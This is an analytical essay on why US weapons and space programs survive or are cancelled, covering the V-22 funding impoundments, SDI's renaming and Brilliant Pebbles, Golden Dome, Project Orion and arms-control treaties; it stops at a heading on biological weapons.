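The V-22 had subcontractors in 47 states, according to Tracy (1992) in *The V-22 Controversy*. Jensen (1991) gives almost 40 states and about 35,000 jobs. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, organized support in the House from members as far apart as Ron Dellums, one of its most liberal, and Bob Dornan, one of its most conservative. Two dozen Marine veterans sat in Congress in 1989, according to Cortinhas (2019) in *Domestic Pressures for the Maintenance of US Defense Expenditure*. Serving officers had to support the president's budget in public, but when legislators asked the head of the Marine Corps, General Alfred Gray, for his personal opinion, he told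 them that nothing else could replace the CH-46.

O'Rourke (2009), in *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft*, calls the Marines' support a key reason why Congress kept the program. Tracy thinks that without that support the V-22 would have looked like pork and probably died. Tracy and Jensen were both Marine officers, so they may overrate the Marines' role, but the F-22 case supports their view, since its supporters lost after Gates had won over the leaders of the Air Force.

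### The independent study

In the fall of 1989 Congress and the Pentagon reached a compromise. Congress voted $255 million for research and development and no new money for production, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, would compare the V-22 with helicopters. In December Chu's office wrote that the study would not affect Cheney's decision, because the V-22 would probably still cost too much. The institute reported in April 1990 that the V-22 was the most cost-effective and survivable choice for every mission it examined. Chu answered that the country still could not afford it.

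This answer was more reasonable than the V-22's supporters allowed. A cost-effectiveness study compares ways of doing a job, and a secretary may decide that the job matters less than other uses of the money. But the Pentagon had never dropped the requirement for a new transport aircraft, so Weldon could argue that Congress was choosing between the V-22 and an older helicopter, and that buying the older helicopter would be pork-barrel spending too. In December 1991 the Pentagon proposed to reopen the CH-46 production line, which had been closed for 20 years, an awkward proposal from a department that said it was committed to advanced technology.

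### The fight over unspent money

Cheney also held back money that Congress had already provided. In December 1989, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood ordered a stop to production spending, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants*. About $200 million from fiscal 1989 was left over.

| Date | What the administration did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
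| February 1990 | Deferred the $200 million | GAO found the deferral unauthorized in March |
| Early 1991 | Asked Congress to rescind the same $200 million | Congress ordered the Pentagon to commit it within 60 days |
| Spring 1991 | Withheld another $165 million, meant for production-type aircraft | GAO found this unauthorized in May |
| 1992 | Withheld $790 million | GAO reported it in June as a rescission that the president should have proposed |

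The law had recently become stricter. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 originally let a president defer spending for policy reasons unless one chamber of Congress objected. A federal appeals court struck down that power in 1987 because the one-chamber veto was unconstitutional. Congress then allowed deferrals only to provide for contingencies, to save money through changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where a specific law permitted them.

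The administration described its first V-22 deferral as a contingency against more sunk costs. It had a fair argument that Congress didn't want production, since Congress had voted no production money for 1990. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that legislators who wanted production would presumably have paid for it. But GAO (1990) pointed out that House and Senate negotiators had rejected a Senate proposal to block money approved earlier, and had written that they expected the Pentagon to spend it so that Congress could still choose production the following year. GAO concluded that the president was replacing Congress's policy with his own. A year later, GAO (1991) quoted the Pentagon's comptroller, Sean O'Keefe, testifying that Cheney had "no intention of proceeding with production".

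Withholding the money might have worked, even though it was illegal. The companies had to absorb cost overruns under a fixed-price contract, and Jensen puts their expected loss at close to $446 million. Cortinhas, drawing on a history by the journalist Richard Whittle, says Cheney hoped the companies would give up if the freeze lasted long enough. They stayed in the program, presumably because they hoped to sell 657 aircraft.

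In 1992 the Pentagon argued that it could not build V-22 aircraft that met Congress's conditions with the money provided. GAO's *Impoundment Control* (1992) answered that doubts about success did not excuse the department from trying. Treating the withheld $790 million as a proposed rescission gave Congress 45 days to pass a bill canceling the money. Congress did not pass one, and the Pentagon released the full amount on August 3, the day the period ended, according to GAO (1992). Two weeks earlier, a V-22 had crashed in front of invited guests at a Marine base in Virginia, killing all seven people aboard.

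The presidential election ended the dispute. Bill Clinton and Al Gore supported the V-22, and Bush needed votes in Texas and Pennsylvania. In October Vice President Dan Quayle announced a new $550 million contract and visited the Boeing plant with Weldon. The administration probably stopped resisting because of the election, but it had already released the money in August.

Tracy also speculates that Cheney attacked the V-22 to distract Congress from strategic weapons he cared about more. Tracy offers no direct evidence, and four years seems a long time to keep up a distraction.

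The V-22 Osprey survived attempts to cancel it and entered service in 2007. By then the planned purchase had shrunk to 458 aircraft, at an estimated total cost of about $53 billion. Whether the aircraft was worth having remained in dispute. At a House hearing in 2009, the committee's chairman, Edolphus Towns, still wanted to "put the Osprey out of its misery".

### Rescissions in 2025 and 2026

The V-22's backers could sustain a long legal fight because their money did not expire during it. The $200 million would have lapsed in September 1991, but that spring Congress made it available until spent. This ruled out a pocket rescission like Donald Trump's in 2025 and 2026. GAO had already warned in 1990 that a late review of plans for an explosives plant in Louisiana could leave too little time to spend the plant's funding, most of which was due to lapse that September.

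Enforcement looks weaker now than it did in 1992, when the Pentagon denied that the 1974 impoundment law applied but still released the money on time. The Trump White House has not yielded to GAO. In the 2025 foreign aid case, the Supreme Court's majority thought the 1974 law probably prevented aid groups from suing under the general law on agency decisions. The head of GAO can sue, but GAO has done so only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the government released the funds.

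A contractor could still demand payment for work under a signed contract, but it probably could not make an unwilling administration sign the next one, which is what Bell and Boeing needed. If a defense secretary repeated Cheney's tactics today, Congress might have to write deadlines into the appropriation from the start, which it did only later for the V-22.

A president can also cancel funding openly, by getting Congress to agree. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid and public broadcasting. Jimmy Carter had earlier won the same kind of agreement to cancel funding for the B-1 bomber, which had much stronger political support.

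### The B-1 bomber

Carter cancelled production of the B-1 in June 1977. The Air Force wanted 244 of the bombers at roughly $100 million each, and Carter judged that older B-52s carrying cruise missiles could do the job for less. Early in 1978 Congress agreed to take back $462 million it had provided for two more aircraft.

But Carter let the Air Force go on testing the four prototypes, partly in case the cruise missiles performed poorly. The tests kept the design alive and some of the engineers at work until 1981, which made it easier for the bomber's backers to wait for a president who agreed with them. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces, and in October 1981 he ordered 100 of a revised version, the B-1B. The B-1 is a revival rather than a failed cancellation, because Carter had beaten its backers in Congress and it took a new president to bring the bomber back.

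### The Space Launch System

Congress ordered the Space Launch System (SLS), a heavy rocket, in 2010 when Barack Obama tried to end Constellation. SLS now launches crews for Artemis, the current Moon program. Each flight costs about $4 billion, four times the first estimates, according to Fortune (2026).

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed retiring the SLS rocket after Artemis III, then planned as the program's first Moon landing, and buying commercial flights instead. Congress instead provided $1.025 billion a year for the rocket from fiscal 2026 to 2029, New Space Economy reports. In January 2026 it also passed a $24.4 billion NASA budget that included money for missions through Artemis V, according to the Orlando Sentinel (2026).

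NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, then cut the program without ending it. In early 2026 he cancelled a more powerful version of SLS and its new upper stage and kept the rocket close to its existing design (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA's inspector general found that contracts for cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). In 2025 Congress had voted extra money to protect SLS, and NASA hopes to pay for the simpler rocket mainly with that money (jatan.space, *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig*).

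In October 2026 Isaacman promised no more programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" (Cowing (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). Two weeks later NASA was still preparing Artemis III, now a test flight (Deal (2026), *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon*), and it plans the first landing for 2028. The attempt to retire SLS has failed so far. Congress's commitment extends only through Artemis V, so the argument over later flights is probably still to come.

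### The space station and the Super Collider

On June 23, 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 against ending the space station. The next day it voted to end the Super Collider. At least 66 members who had voted to keep the station did not vote to keep the collider.

Both programs had important work in Texas, and both had grown far more expensive. Reagan had proposed a space station in 1984 for about $8 billion, and by 1993 NASA had spent roughly that much without launching any of it. The same members of Congress voted on both programs, after the Cold War had ended and under the same pressure to reduce the deficit. These shared conditions can't explain why the results differed.

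| | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partners | Canada, Japan and European governments, under a 1988 agreement | One pledge, from India |
| Contracts | Major work at NASA centers in Alabama, Texas and Ohio, and at companies in California | Largest share of the work in Texas |
| Redesign | Clinton ordered a cheaper version in early 1993 | Managers refused to build a smaller ring |
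| Presidential effort | Clinton chose the new design six days before the vote and lobbied for it | Clinton supported it but made less effort |

All four differences favored the station, so a single pair of votes can't show which one mattered, or whether something else did, such as the popularity of astronauts. Earlier House votes, which the station survived by 67 votes in 1991 and 56 in 1992, help a little. The foreign partners and the spread of contracts were much the same in those years, so neither can have been enough to preserve those margins. The redesign and Clinton's lobbying were new in 1993 and may have supplied the last few votes.

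Russia joined the space station project later that year, and in June 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. Russia's entry gave members a new reason to vote for it, since the project would employ Russian engineers who might otherwise have sold their skills to hostile governments. It may also have helped that the new design was more settled by then and that the House had already cancelled one big science project.

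The station was also safer than the one-vote margin suggests. Five days later the House voted 220 to 196 against a second attempt to end it. Even if the House had voted to end the station, the Senate might have saved it, as it had saved the collider in 1992. Comparing the two programs rules out several causes that they shared, but it only suggests which of the others saved the station.

### What seems to protect a program

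A weapon's best protection is probably a military service that wants it and is willing to contradict its own secretary. The Marines did this for the V-22, while the Air Force's leaders gave up the F-22. But Carter canceled the B-1 despite the Air Force's support for it, and SLS survived in 2025 although the administration that ran NASA wanted to retire it.

Contracts in many districts help build a coalition, but they did not save the F-22. They seem to work best when legislators can also cite someone other than a contractor who says the country needs the program.

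Foreign partners make a program more embarrassing to cancel and can bring in votes from people who care about alliances, but they don't guarantee its survival. NASA's planned lunar station, the Gateway, was to include modules from international partners, and Congress had funded it in 2025. The Space Review reports that NASA still stopped developing it in 2026 and turned to a base on the Moon's surface.

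A convincing substitute makes a program much easier to end. Gates could offer the F-35 in place of the F-22, and Carter could offer cruise missiles in place of the B-1. Cheney had only old helicopters to offer the Marines in place of the V-22. The collider had no American substitute either, but most House members did not think the country needed what it would produce. A lack of alternatives seems to protect a program only when Congress believes the job must be done. Congress seems to believe this about returning to the Moon, so SLS will be in more danger if SpaceX's Starship or Blue Origin's New Glenn can take over its part of the trip.

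## Downsizing and renaming: the Strategic Defense Initiative after the Cold War

The V-22 clearly survived, since it kept its name and entered service. The fate of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program, nicknamed "Star Wars", is harder to judge. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the organization that ran SDI. Yet the administration requested $3.8 billion for the renamed organization, the same amount Congress had provided the year before.

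### Five checks for a real ending

A change of name is weak evidence that a program has ended. Five other things are worth checking:

- Money: how much does the government spend on the work now, compared with what it actually spent before?
- Staff and offices: do the same people still work together?
- Technical work: is anyone still building and testing the central technology?
- Mission: is the work still meant to solve the same problem?
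- Legal authority: does the law still allow the government to build the thing?

A program's mission can change while its technical work continues. President Johnson's Sentinel missile defense was meant to protect cities, but in 1969 President Nixon assigned the same components to protect missile silos and renamed the system Safeguard. Funding can be an unreliable guide to whether a program has ended, because some budgets are secret. Some surveillance research, for example, continued under other names with secret budgets after Congress stopped funding it openly in 2003. Parts of a large program can also end while others continue.

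### What Reagan started

In the *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The speech began a research program and left any decision to build a defense to a later president. In April 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run the program.

Much of the research was already under way when SDI began. In *What Did We Get For Our $30-Billion Investment in SDI/BMD?* (1993), James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, two former directors of the SDI organization, wrote that it took over about $1.8 billion of existing work in 1984, and that only $50 million of this went to new projects. They were defending their own record, but if their figures are right, SDI began largely as a new name for older programs.

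A long-range missile is easiest to find during its boost phase, the first few minutes, when its engines are burning. It then releases its warheads and decoys, which coast through space before falling to their targets. One hit during the boost phase could destroy as many as ten warheads, but the defensive weapon had to be close by, which for missiles launched deep inside the Soviet Union meant in orbit.

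SDI mainly studied interceptors, which would destroy missiles by crashing into them, and beam weapons, which would use lasers or particle beams. Baucom (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, writes that beam weapons already looked too immature and expensive for an early defense when SDI's organization opened. Its first detailed plan, in 1987, relied on interceptors, some on the ground and others in large orbiting "garages". According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), the estimated cost fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989. The Pentagon lowered the estimate by redesigning the system, buying less of it and changing how it estimated costs.

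### Brilliant Pebbles

The garages were expensive, and a single enemy shot could destroy every interceptor inside one. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed instead scattering thousands of small interceptors, called Brilliant Pebbles, around the Earth. Each would weigh about two kilograms and carry its own sensors and computer, so it could find and hit a missile without help. A "life jacket" around each interceptor would supply power and communications until an attack began.

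Wood hoped mass production would reduce the price of each interceptor to $100,000, and he considered about 7,000 a reasonable number. The total would be only about $700 million before launch costs. In 1990 the organization replaced the garages with Brilliant Pebbles and planned for about 4,000.

Many Democrats in Congress objected. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, looked favorably on ground-based defenses, but critics of the space-based parts said deploying them would violate the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Others doubted that the technology would work. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers complained in the Los Angeles Times article *'Brilliant Pebbles' a Last Hope?* that a big new idea for SDI came along every year or so and that the program seemed to have "very shallow roots". In 1992 GAO found that the SDI organization had called a test flight 90% successful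 after lowering the test's goals.

### From a Soviet attack to Scuds

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal from defending against a massive Soviet attack to stopping accidental launches and small attacks from any country. The planned number of Brilliant Pebbles fell to about 1,000.

The Gulf War began the same month, and Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Abrahamson and Cooper write that several influential senators were visiting Tel Aviv during a Scud attack and had to enter a bomb shelter. That December, Congress passed the Missile Defense Act, which set goals for the early deployment of "theater" defenses against shorter-range missiles and one ground-based site to protect the United States. The act kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the first deployment but allowed research on it to continue.

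In January 1993 the Pentagon changed Brilliant Pebbles from a weapon it planned to buy into a technology demonstration. It renamed the program Advanced Interceptor Technology and canceled three of the four planned hardware and concept tests. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) shows that the value of the program's two main contracts nonetheless rose from $658 million in 1991 to about $1.2 billion, partly because the work would now take until 2000.

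Aspin made the announcement four months later, on May 13. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization became the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, and its director would report to an under secretary instead of directly to the secretary. Theater defense became the first priority, defense of the United States the second, and more advanced technology the third.

A review of the whole defense budget that September confirmed that theater defense came before defense of the United States. According to Lang's Army account in *SMDC History* (2016), the plan was to spend $18 billion on missile defense through fiscal 1999, compared with $39 billion under Bush. Theater defense would get $12 billion. Defense of the United States would get about $600 million a year, in case a more serious threat appeared.

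The Air Force took over the Brilliant Pebbles interceptor program in June 1993, and Congress cut the program's $640 million request for fiscal 1994 to $35 million. In December the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization told both contractors, Martin Marietta and TRW, to stop work. The government had spent nearly $1.1 billion on the interceptors since October 1989. The contractors never carried out the flight tests planned for fiscal 1994 and 1995.

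### Was the budget really cut?

| Fiscal year | Billions of dollars a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1993 | 3.4 on average | Spending, including the Energy Department's share |
| 1993 | 3.8 | Money Congress provided |
| 1994 | 6.4 | Bush's request |
| 1994 | 3.8 | Clinton's request |
| 1994 | About 2.8 | Money Congress provided |
| 1995–1999 | 3.6 on average | Plan after the 1993 review |

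SDI funding through fiscal 1993 totaled $30.4 billion. In *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Spring (1993) called Clinton's 1994 request a 40% cut. That is true only in comparison with the $6.4 billion Bush had planned; the request was no lower than what Congress had provided for 1993. Congress probably would not have provided Bush's $6.4 billion, since GAO found that it had given SDI an average of 29% less than presidents requested between 1985 and 1993. Congress then cut Clinton's request by about a quarter.

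### Did SDI end in 1993?

Spring, who supported missile defense, accused Aspin of "renaming it and claiming it as his own". All the main systems that Aspin might deploy had come from SDI, including the longer-range theater interceptor THAAD and the ground-based interceptor for defending the United States. The Christian Science Monitor likewise judged in its editorial *`Star Wars'* (1993) that the most significant actual change was bureaucratic.

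Army records also suggest continuity. Eleven days after the announcement, the Army renamed its missile-defense office, and the official memorandum said the change would "not affect your mission or resources" (Lang 2018, *SMDC History*). But that office worked only on ground-based defenses, so its survival is weak evidence that work on space weapons also continued.

The case for a real cancellation rests mainly on Brilliant Pebbles. Work on some of the beam weapons had also stopped before Clinton took office. In 1991 the organization canceled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and aiming beams, after spending $600 million on it. It also reduced the free electron laser, a ground-based weapon, to basic research, although it had already built a $72.4 million test facility. The laser was due to move to the Army in fiscal 1994, and the Army planned to add no money. But GAO reported in June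 1993 that the organization was keeping its space-based chemical laser and particle beam programs.

The five checks give different results for the organization and for Brilliant Pebbles:

| Check | The organization | Brilliant Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fell by about a quarter in 1994 | Congress cut the 1994 request by about 95% |
| Staff and offices | Continued under a new name, with less access to the secretary | Moved to the Air Force; contractors stopped work |
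| Technical work | Theater and ground-based systems went ahead | Flight tests never took place, though some parts could be used elsewhere |
| Mission | Mainly short-range missiles instead of a Soviet attack | Nobody else took over the plan for a shield of orbiting interceptors |
| Legal authority | Congress had ordered early deployment | Congress had excluded it from the first deployment |

The organization was downsized and renamed, while Brilliant Pebbles was canceled. Congress had restricted these interceptors in 1991 and cut most of their funding only after Aspin's speech, so the speech did not decide what happened to them.

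Space-based interceptors were probably in a weaker position because fewer of their backers had an immediate use for them. The Army and Navy wanted theater defenses to protect their own forces, and the Gulf War had shown the need for them. Brilliant Pebbles had the support of two large contractors and a national laboratory, but the Soviet attack it was designed to stop had become unlikely. Deploying it would also have conflicted with a treaty that many in Congress wanted to keep.

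### The return of space-based interceptors

In January 2002 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld renamed the organization again, as the Missile Defense Agency. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that June, which removed one obstacle to weapons in space. The agency concentrated on land- and sea-based defenses, but supporters continued to advocate orbiting interceptors. High Frontier, a group that campaigned to revive Brilliant Pebbles, cites the support of Mike Griffin, a former deputy director of SDI. Griffin later became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and argued that a modern system would cost $20 billion.

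On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a new missile shield for the United States that would include interceptors in space. He first called it Iron Dome for America but soon renamed it Golden Dome, partly to avoid confusion with Israel's Iron Dome. The order revived the central idea behind Brilliant Pebbles, which the government had ended about 31 years earlier. Like Brilliant Pebbles, the new interceptors would ram missiles during their boost phase, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Aviation Week's *Missile Defense Agency Highlights Golden Dome Supporting Role* reports that the agency now has a supporting role in the program.

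The interceptors are still the most expensive part. The administration first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion and later at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The space layer would account for about $730 billion of that, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). The layer would have 7,800 interceptors but could engage only about ten missiles at once, because satellites in low orbit keep moving and only a few are close enough to any launch site during the minutes when a missile is boosting.

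CBO's number of interceptors is close to Wood's, but its cost estimate is about a thousand times Wood's $700 million. Wood's figure, unlike CBO's, leaves out launches, but the gap is still large enough to make a cheap version look unlikely. General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, has conceded that the space interceptors may cost too much to build.

Golden Dome's goal may also be narrowing, as SDI's did in 1991. Trump promised a shield against all missile threats, but the title of an October 2026 Arms Control Association report, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, describes a more limited purpose. A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders.

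### Golden Dome's funding problem

Congress cut SDI's funding requests in the yearly budget, but Golden Dome's first $23 billion came through a reconciliation law in 2025. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority, outside the usual appropriations process. Six months later, appropriators still had no full plan for how the Pentagon would spend the money, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don't know* (2026).

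This gave the program a fast start but left it with little regular funding. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $17.5 billion, of which $17.1 billion would have to come from another reconciliation law. The House's regular defense bill contains only the other $398 million, according to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee also cut the request in its draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are unlikely to use reconciliation to fund the program.

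Work continues for now with money already committed to contracts, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026). In August Guetlein said that 90% of the funding had been committed. The same month, he warned that there would be "no Golden Dome" unless Congress prioritized its funding (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

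Golden Dome has supporters in Congress, including a caucus devoted to it, and companies are competing to build the interceptors. But it is also closely tied to President Trump. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) quotes a former defense official who saw that association, the program's cost and partisan disputes as dangers to it. A later administration could drop the name and keep the ground-based defenses, much as Aspin did with SDI in 1993.

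## Termination by treaty: Project Orion, missile defense and banned weapons

The 1972 treaty that hindered Brilliant Pebbles had already limited an earlier American missile defense. Supporters of arms control often credit treaties with ending programs that generals, laboratories and contractors would have kept. A treaty lets a president say that the other side gave something up too, and it makes the program harder for later presidents to revive.

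Skeptics argue that governments give up by treaty only what they no longer want. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) partly supports them, noting that Cold War agreements rarely changed either side's planned nuclear forces much. If the skeptics are right, programs should already be shrinking or dead when governments sign, but if treaties do end programs, some should still be healthy at that point.

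### How Orion was meant to fly

Project Orion was an American design for a spacecraft driven by nuclear bombs. The ship would throw a small bomb behind it about once a second. Each bomb would carry inert material, which the explosion would turn into a jet of hot gas aimed at the ship. The jet would strike a large metal plate, the "pusher", and shock absorbers would spread out each blow so that the crew felt only a few times normal gravity.

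The gas would reach about 120,000 degrees where it hit the plate, but only for a few hundred millionths of a second. According to *Orion Space Propulsion* (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965), that would be too short a time to burn away more than a thin surface layer.

Orion's attraction was its high exhaust speed. A rocket moves by throwing material backward, and the faster it throws, the less material it has to carry. The ship's starting weight divided by its final weight equals *e* (about 2.7) raised to the power of the speed change divided by the exhaust speed. *Death of a Project* (Dyson, 1965) gives upper limits on exhaust speed of about 4 kilometers per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets that heat gas in a reactor. The performance Nance and colleagues expected from a first Orion engine corresponds to 18 to 25 kilometers per second.

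For a journey that needs a total speed change of 16 kilometers per second, a chemical rocket would have to weigh 55 times as much at the start as at the end. The ratio is about 7 for the reactor rocket and a little over 2 for an Orion with an exhaust speed of 20 kilometers per second.

The early designs would have taken off from the ground and needed about 800 explosions to reach orbit, according to an account on the website Mediamatic. According to *Project Orion* (Kantrowitz, 2002), Freeman Dyson, a physicist who spent 15 months on the project, calculated in 1959 that the fallout might cause about one extra cancer per mission and decided that this was too many. A later, smaller version would have ridden into space on a Saturn rocket and taken eight people and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back.

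Orion's engineers flew a 300-pound model about 200 feet into the air with five charges of TNT, but they never propelled anything with a nuclear explosion. The project cost $10 million over seven years, less than 1% of what the government later spent on the Super Collider.

### The search for a sponsor

Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer, led the work at General Atomic, a division of General Dynamics in San Diego. The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for a $1 million study in 1958. NASA turned Orion down in early 1960, saying it could hardly divert money from nearer-term projects, and the Air Force took over.

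The law allowed the Air Force to fund only military projects. The officials who ran Orion were interested in exploring the planets, but each year they had to justify their request for money by arguing that the country needed the ship for war. Dyson thought this was disastrous, because the Pentagon's civilian leaders could easily see that the military uses were weak or undesirable.

Some generals wanted Orion to power a warship. In January 1961 Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, signed a requirement for a huge armed base in orbit. In 1962 Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's top general, sought $1.36 billion over five years for the base and its engine, or 18% of the Air Force's planned spending on space development. The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think*, which draws on declassified papers, reports that the Secretary of the Air Force never passed the request on because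 he knew Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would refuse it. In November 1962 McNamara's research chief, Harold Brown, wrote to Power that it was "far from clear" that Orion deserved a substantial investment.

On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water (quoted in Bille 2022). The ban therefore covered Orion's bombs, even though they were for propulsion.

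NASA had finally given the project a small study contract that July. In 1964 the Air Force grew tired of paying for a project McNamara would not let expand, and said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA decided in December not to do so and announced this in January 1965. The Air Force formally ended Orion on June 30, according to Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion*.

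### Would Orion have died anyway?

Dyson held four groups responsible and thought that all of them had respectable motives:

- The Defense Department took Orion for another expensive Air Force scheme of doubtful military value.
- NASA's leaders wanted to keep the space program popular. They expected people to imagine a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida".
- Most promoters of the test ban had never heard of Orion. The rest knew it only as a plan for military operations in space.
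- Scientists cared more about instruments than engines, and many would rather have had a new telescope.

Dyson belonged to the third group as well. He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He also testified to the Senate in favor of the treaty, which he told Retro Report "meant death to Orion". In a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he said he had clearly preferred the test ban.

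The treaty was probably not the main reason for Orion's shutdown, although the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion* names it as the main reason given. NASA had refused Orion twice and the Pentagon had refused to expand it before the treaty was signed. Dyson recalled in Web of Stories' *Project Orion* that by the time he left, in 1959, Wernher von Braun's chemical rockets were clearly going to win.

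The treaty also allowed years of further engineering work on Orion. The engineers planned to test the pusher plate mainly with ordinary explosives, plus a few underground nuclear shots, which were still legal. The government also spent about $1.4 billion on Orion's closest rival, a reactor-heated rocket that the treaty did not forbid, and cancelled it in 1973 with no Mars mission in prospect.

Orion would probably have been cancelled even without the treaty, though perhaps a year or two later. But after 1963, anyone who wanted to fly the ship would first have had to change or leave a popular treaty, which gave cautious NASA officials one more reason to say no. The treaty may have done more to prevent a revival than to cause the original cancellation.

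Orion is also weak evidence of what treaties can do to an entrenched program. Its engineers were devoted and two famous generals supported it, but it had only one main contractor and hardly any jobs for legislators to defend.

### Safeguard

Safeguard, the missile defense system that President Nixon adapted from Johnson's Sentinel, was far larger. It used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, the Spartan for warheads still in space and the faster, short-range Sprint for any that got through. In March 1969 the administration proposed a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to deny Safeguard funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The surviving first phase had only two sites.

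*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how this opposition turned some of Safeguard's strongest backers into supporters of a treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics would produce a much better defense than the Soviets could build, and they had wanted any agreement to permit all 12 sites. By the fall they doubted Congress would pay for the sites. A treaty could at least hold the Soviet Union to the level of missile defense Congress would accept for the United States.

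American negotiators proposed low limits on missile defenses in April 1970, and the Soviets agreed in principle. Senators then began to seem willing to fund more sites if the sites protected missile silos. Laird and Packard regretted the offer and pushed for four American sites against one Soviet site, but Nixon eventually settled for equal numbers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 26, 1972, allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one near its capital and one at a missile field. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The United States was already building at two missile fields when the treaty was signed, and because the treaty allowed only one, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird stopped work on the one in Montana.

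The other site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on September 28, 1975, according to Lang. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) gives the date as October 1. The site had 100 interceptors and a workforce of about 1,900. On October 2 the House voted to shut it down. The Senate agreed in November, and the mission formally ended on February 10, 1976. The system had cost almost $6 billion, according to the history website Clio.

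The treaty permitted the site that Congress closed, but it also made the site hard to justify by limiting it to 100 interceptors. That was too few to stop a large attack, because the Soviets were putting several warheads on each missile. The Pentagon's interest had also faded, and in 1973 it told the Army to plan for reduced operations from fiscal 1977.

The remaining backers were mostly local. School enrollment around the town of Langdon fell by about half after the closure, and one town that had installed a new water system could no longer afford a meter reader, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC*.

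The history of Safeguard partly supports both sides of the argument. Congress had restricted the program before the talks began, as the skeptics would expect, but Laird and Packard still wanted more than the treaty allowed.

### Intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence that a treaty can end a weapons program the armed forces want. The Soviet Union had been deploying the new SS-20 missile since the 1970s, and the United States responded in late 1983 by placing Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev then agreed to ban all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

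By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, including 654 SS-20s. The United States destroyed 846, including 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post at a missile assembly plant in each country. They carried out 1,391 inspections in 13 years, the Acronym Institute reports.

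Many of these missiles were nearly new, and both militaries had uses for them. Woolf (2020) points out in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that NATO had said it needed the American missiles even if the Soviets limited the SS-20. NATO's commander, General Bernard Rogers, criticized the agreement. Gorbachev overruled Soviet officers who objected to losing 239 SS-23 missiles, which they said could fly only 400 kilometers and so fell outside the ban.

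Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and Woolf thinks his coming to power mattered at least as much as the American deployment. The American services also gave up less than one would think from the numbers, because they kept cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Industry went on building the sea-launched version. Both countries could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. A weapon's institutional backers will probably accept a ban more readily if they can keep a closely related program.

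### Biological weapons

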